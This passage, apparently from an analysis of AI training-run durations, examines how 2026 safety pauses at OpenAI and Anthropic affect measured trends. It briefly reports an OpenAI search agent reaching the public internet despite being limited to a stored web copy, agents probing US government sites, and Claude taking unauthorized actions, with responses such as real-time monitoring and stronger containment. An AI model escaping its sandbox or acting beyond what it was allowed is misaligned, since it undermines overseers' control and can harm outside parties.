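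OpenAI reported a longer delay in the same announcement. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August while the company did smaller runs to study the models' behavior and test its safeguards. Many other jobs involving Astra, a new model with strong hacking abilities, also had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. If Astra's pretraining was already complete, these weeks fell between two phases of its training and would lengthen the calendar time from the first step to the last, but not the total duration of the phases.

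OpenAI's September pause began with one run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a search task reached the public internet on 20 September, although it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

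That wording leaves some doubt about how much training stopped. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, OpenAI could have continued ordinary pretraining, in which a model only predicts text, and a model at that stage might have lost no time that month. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the pause more simply as a halt to training the company's latest models. OpenAI also expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, so safety stoppages may become a regular part of long runs.

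Anthropic's first slowdown affected only part of its training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks. Anthropic wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. A run that uses many environments can continue without some of them, but it could take longer if the model has to practice the missing tasks later. Anthropic also moved pretraining researchers to security work, which could delay the next model without changing the length of any run.

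In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed far enough by January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the model's parameters, from theft.

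StanislavKrym (2026) calls this a pause in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, but the passage from Amodei quoted in the post describes a later start date. A commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. In that case, the delay would have set the company back by less than six weeks. The announcement doesn't settle the question. Either way, the weeks before pretraining starts don't count toward the new model's training duration.

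The delay could still slightly lower a measured trend, because Epoch AI dates runs by publication. For example, if two releases were due two years apart and the second came out six weeks late, growth of 1.4x per year would appear as 1.37x.
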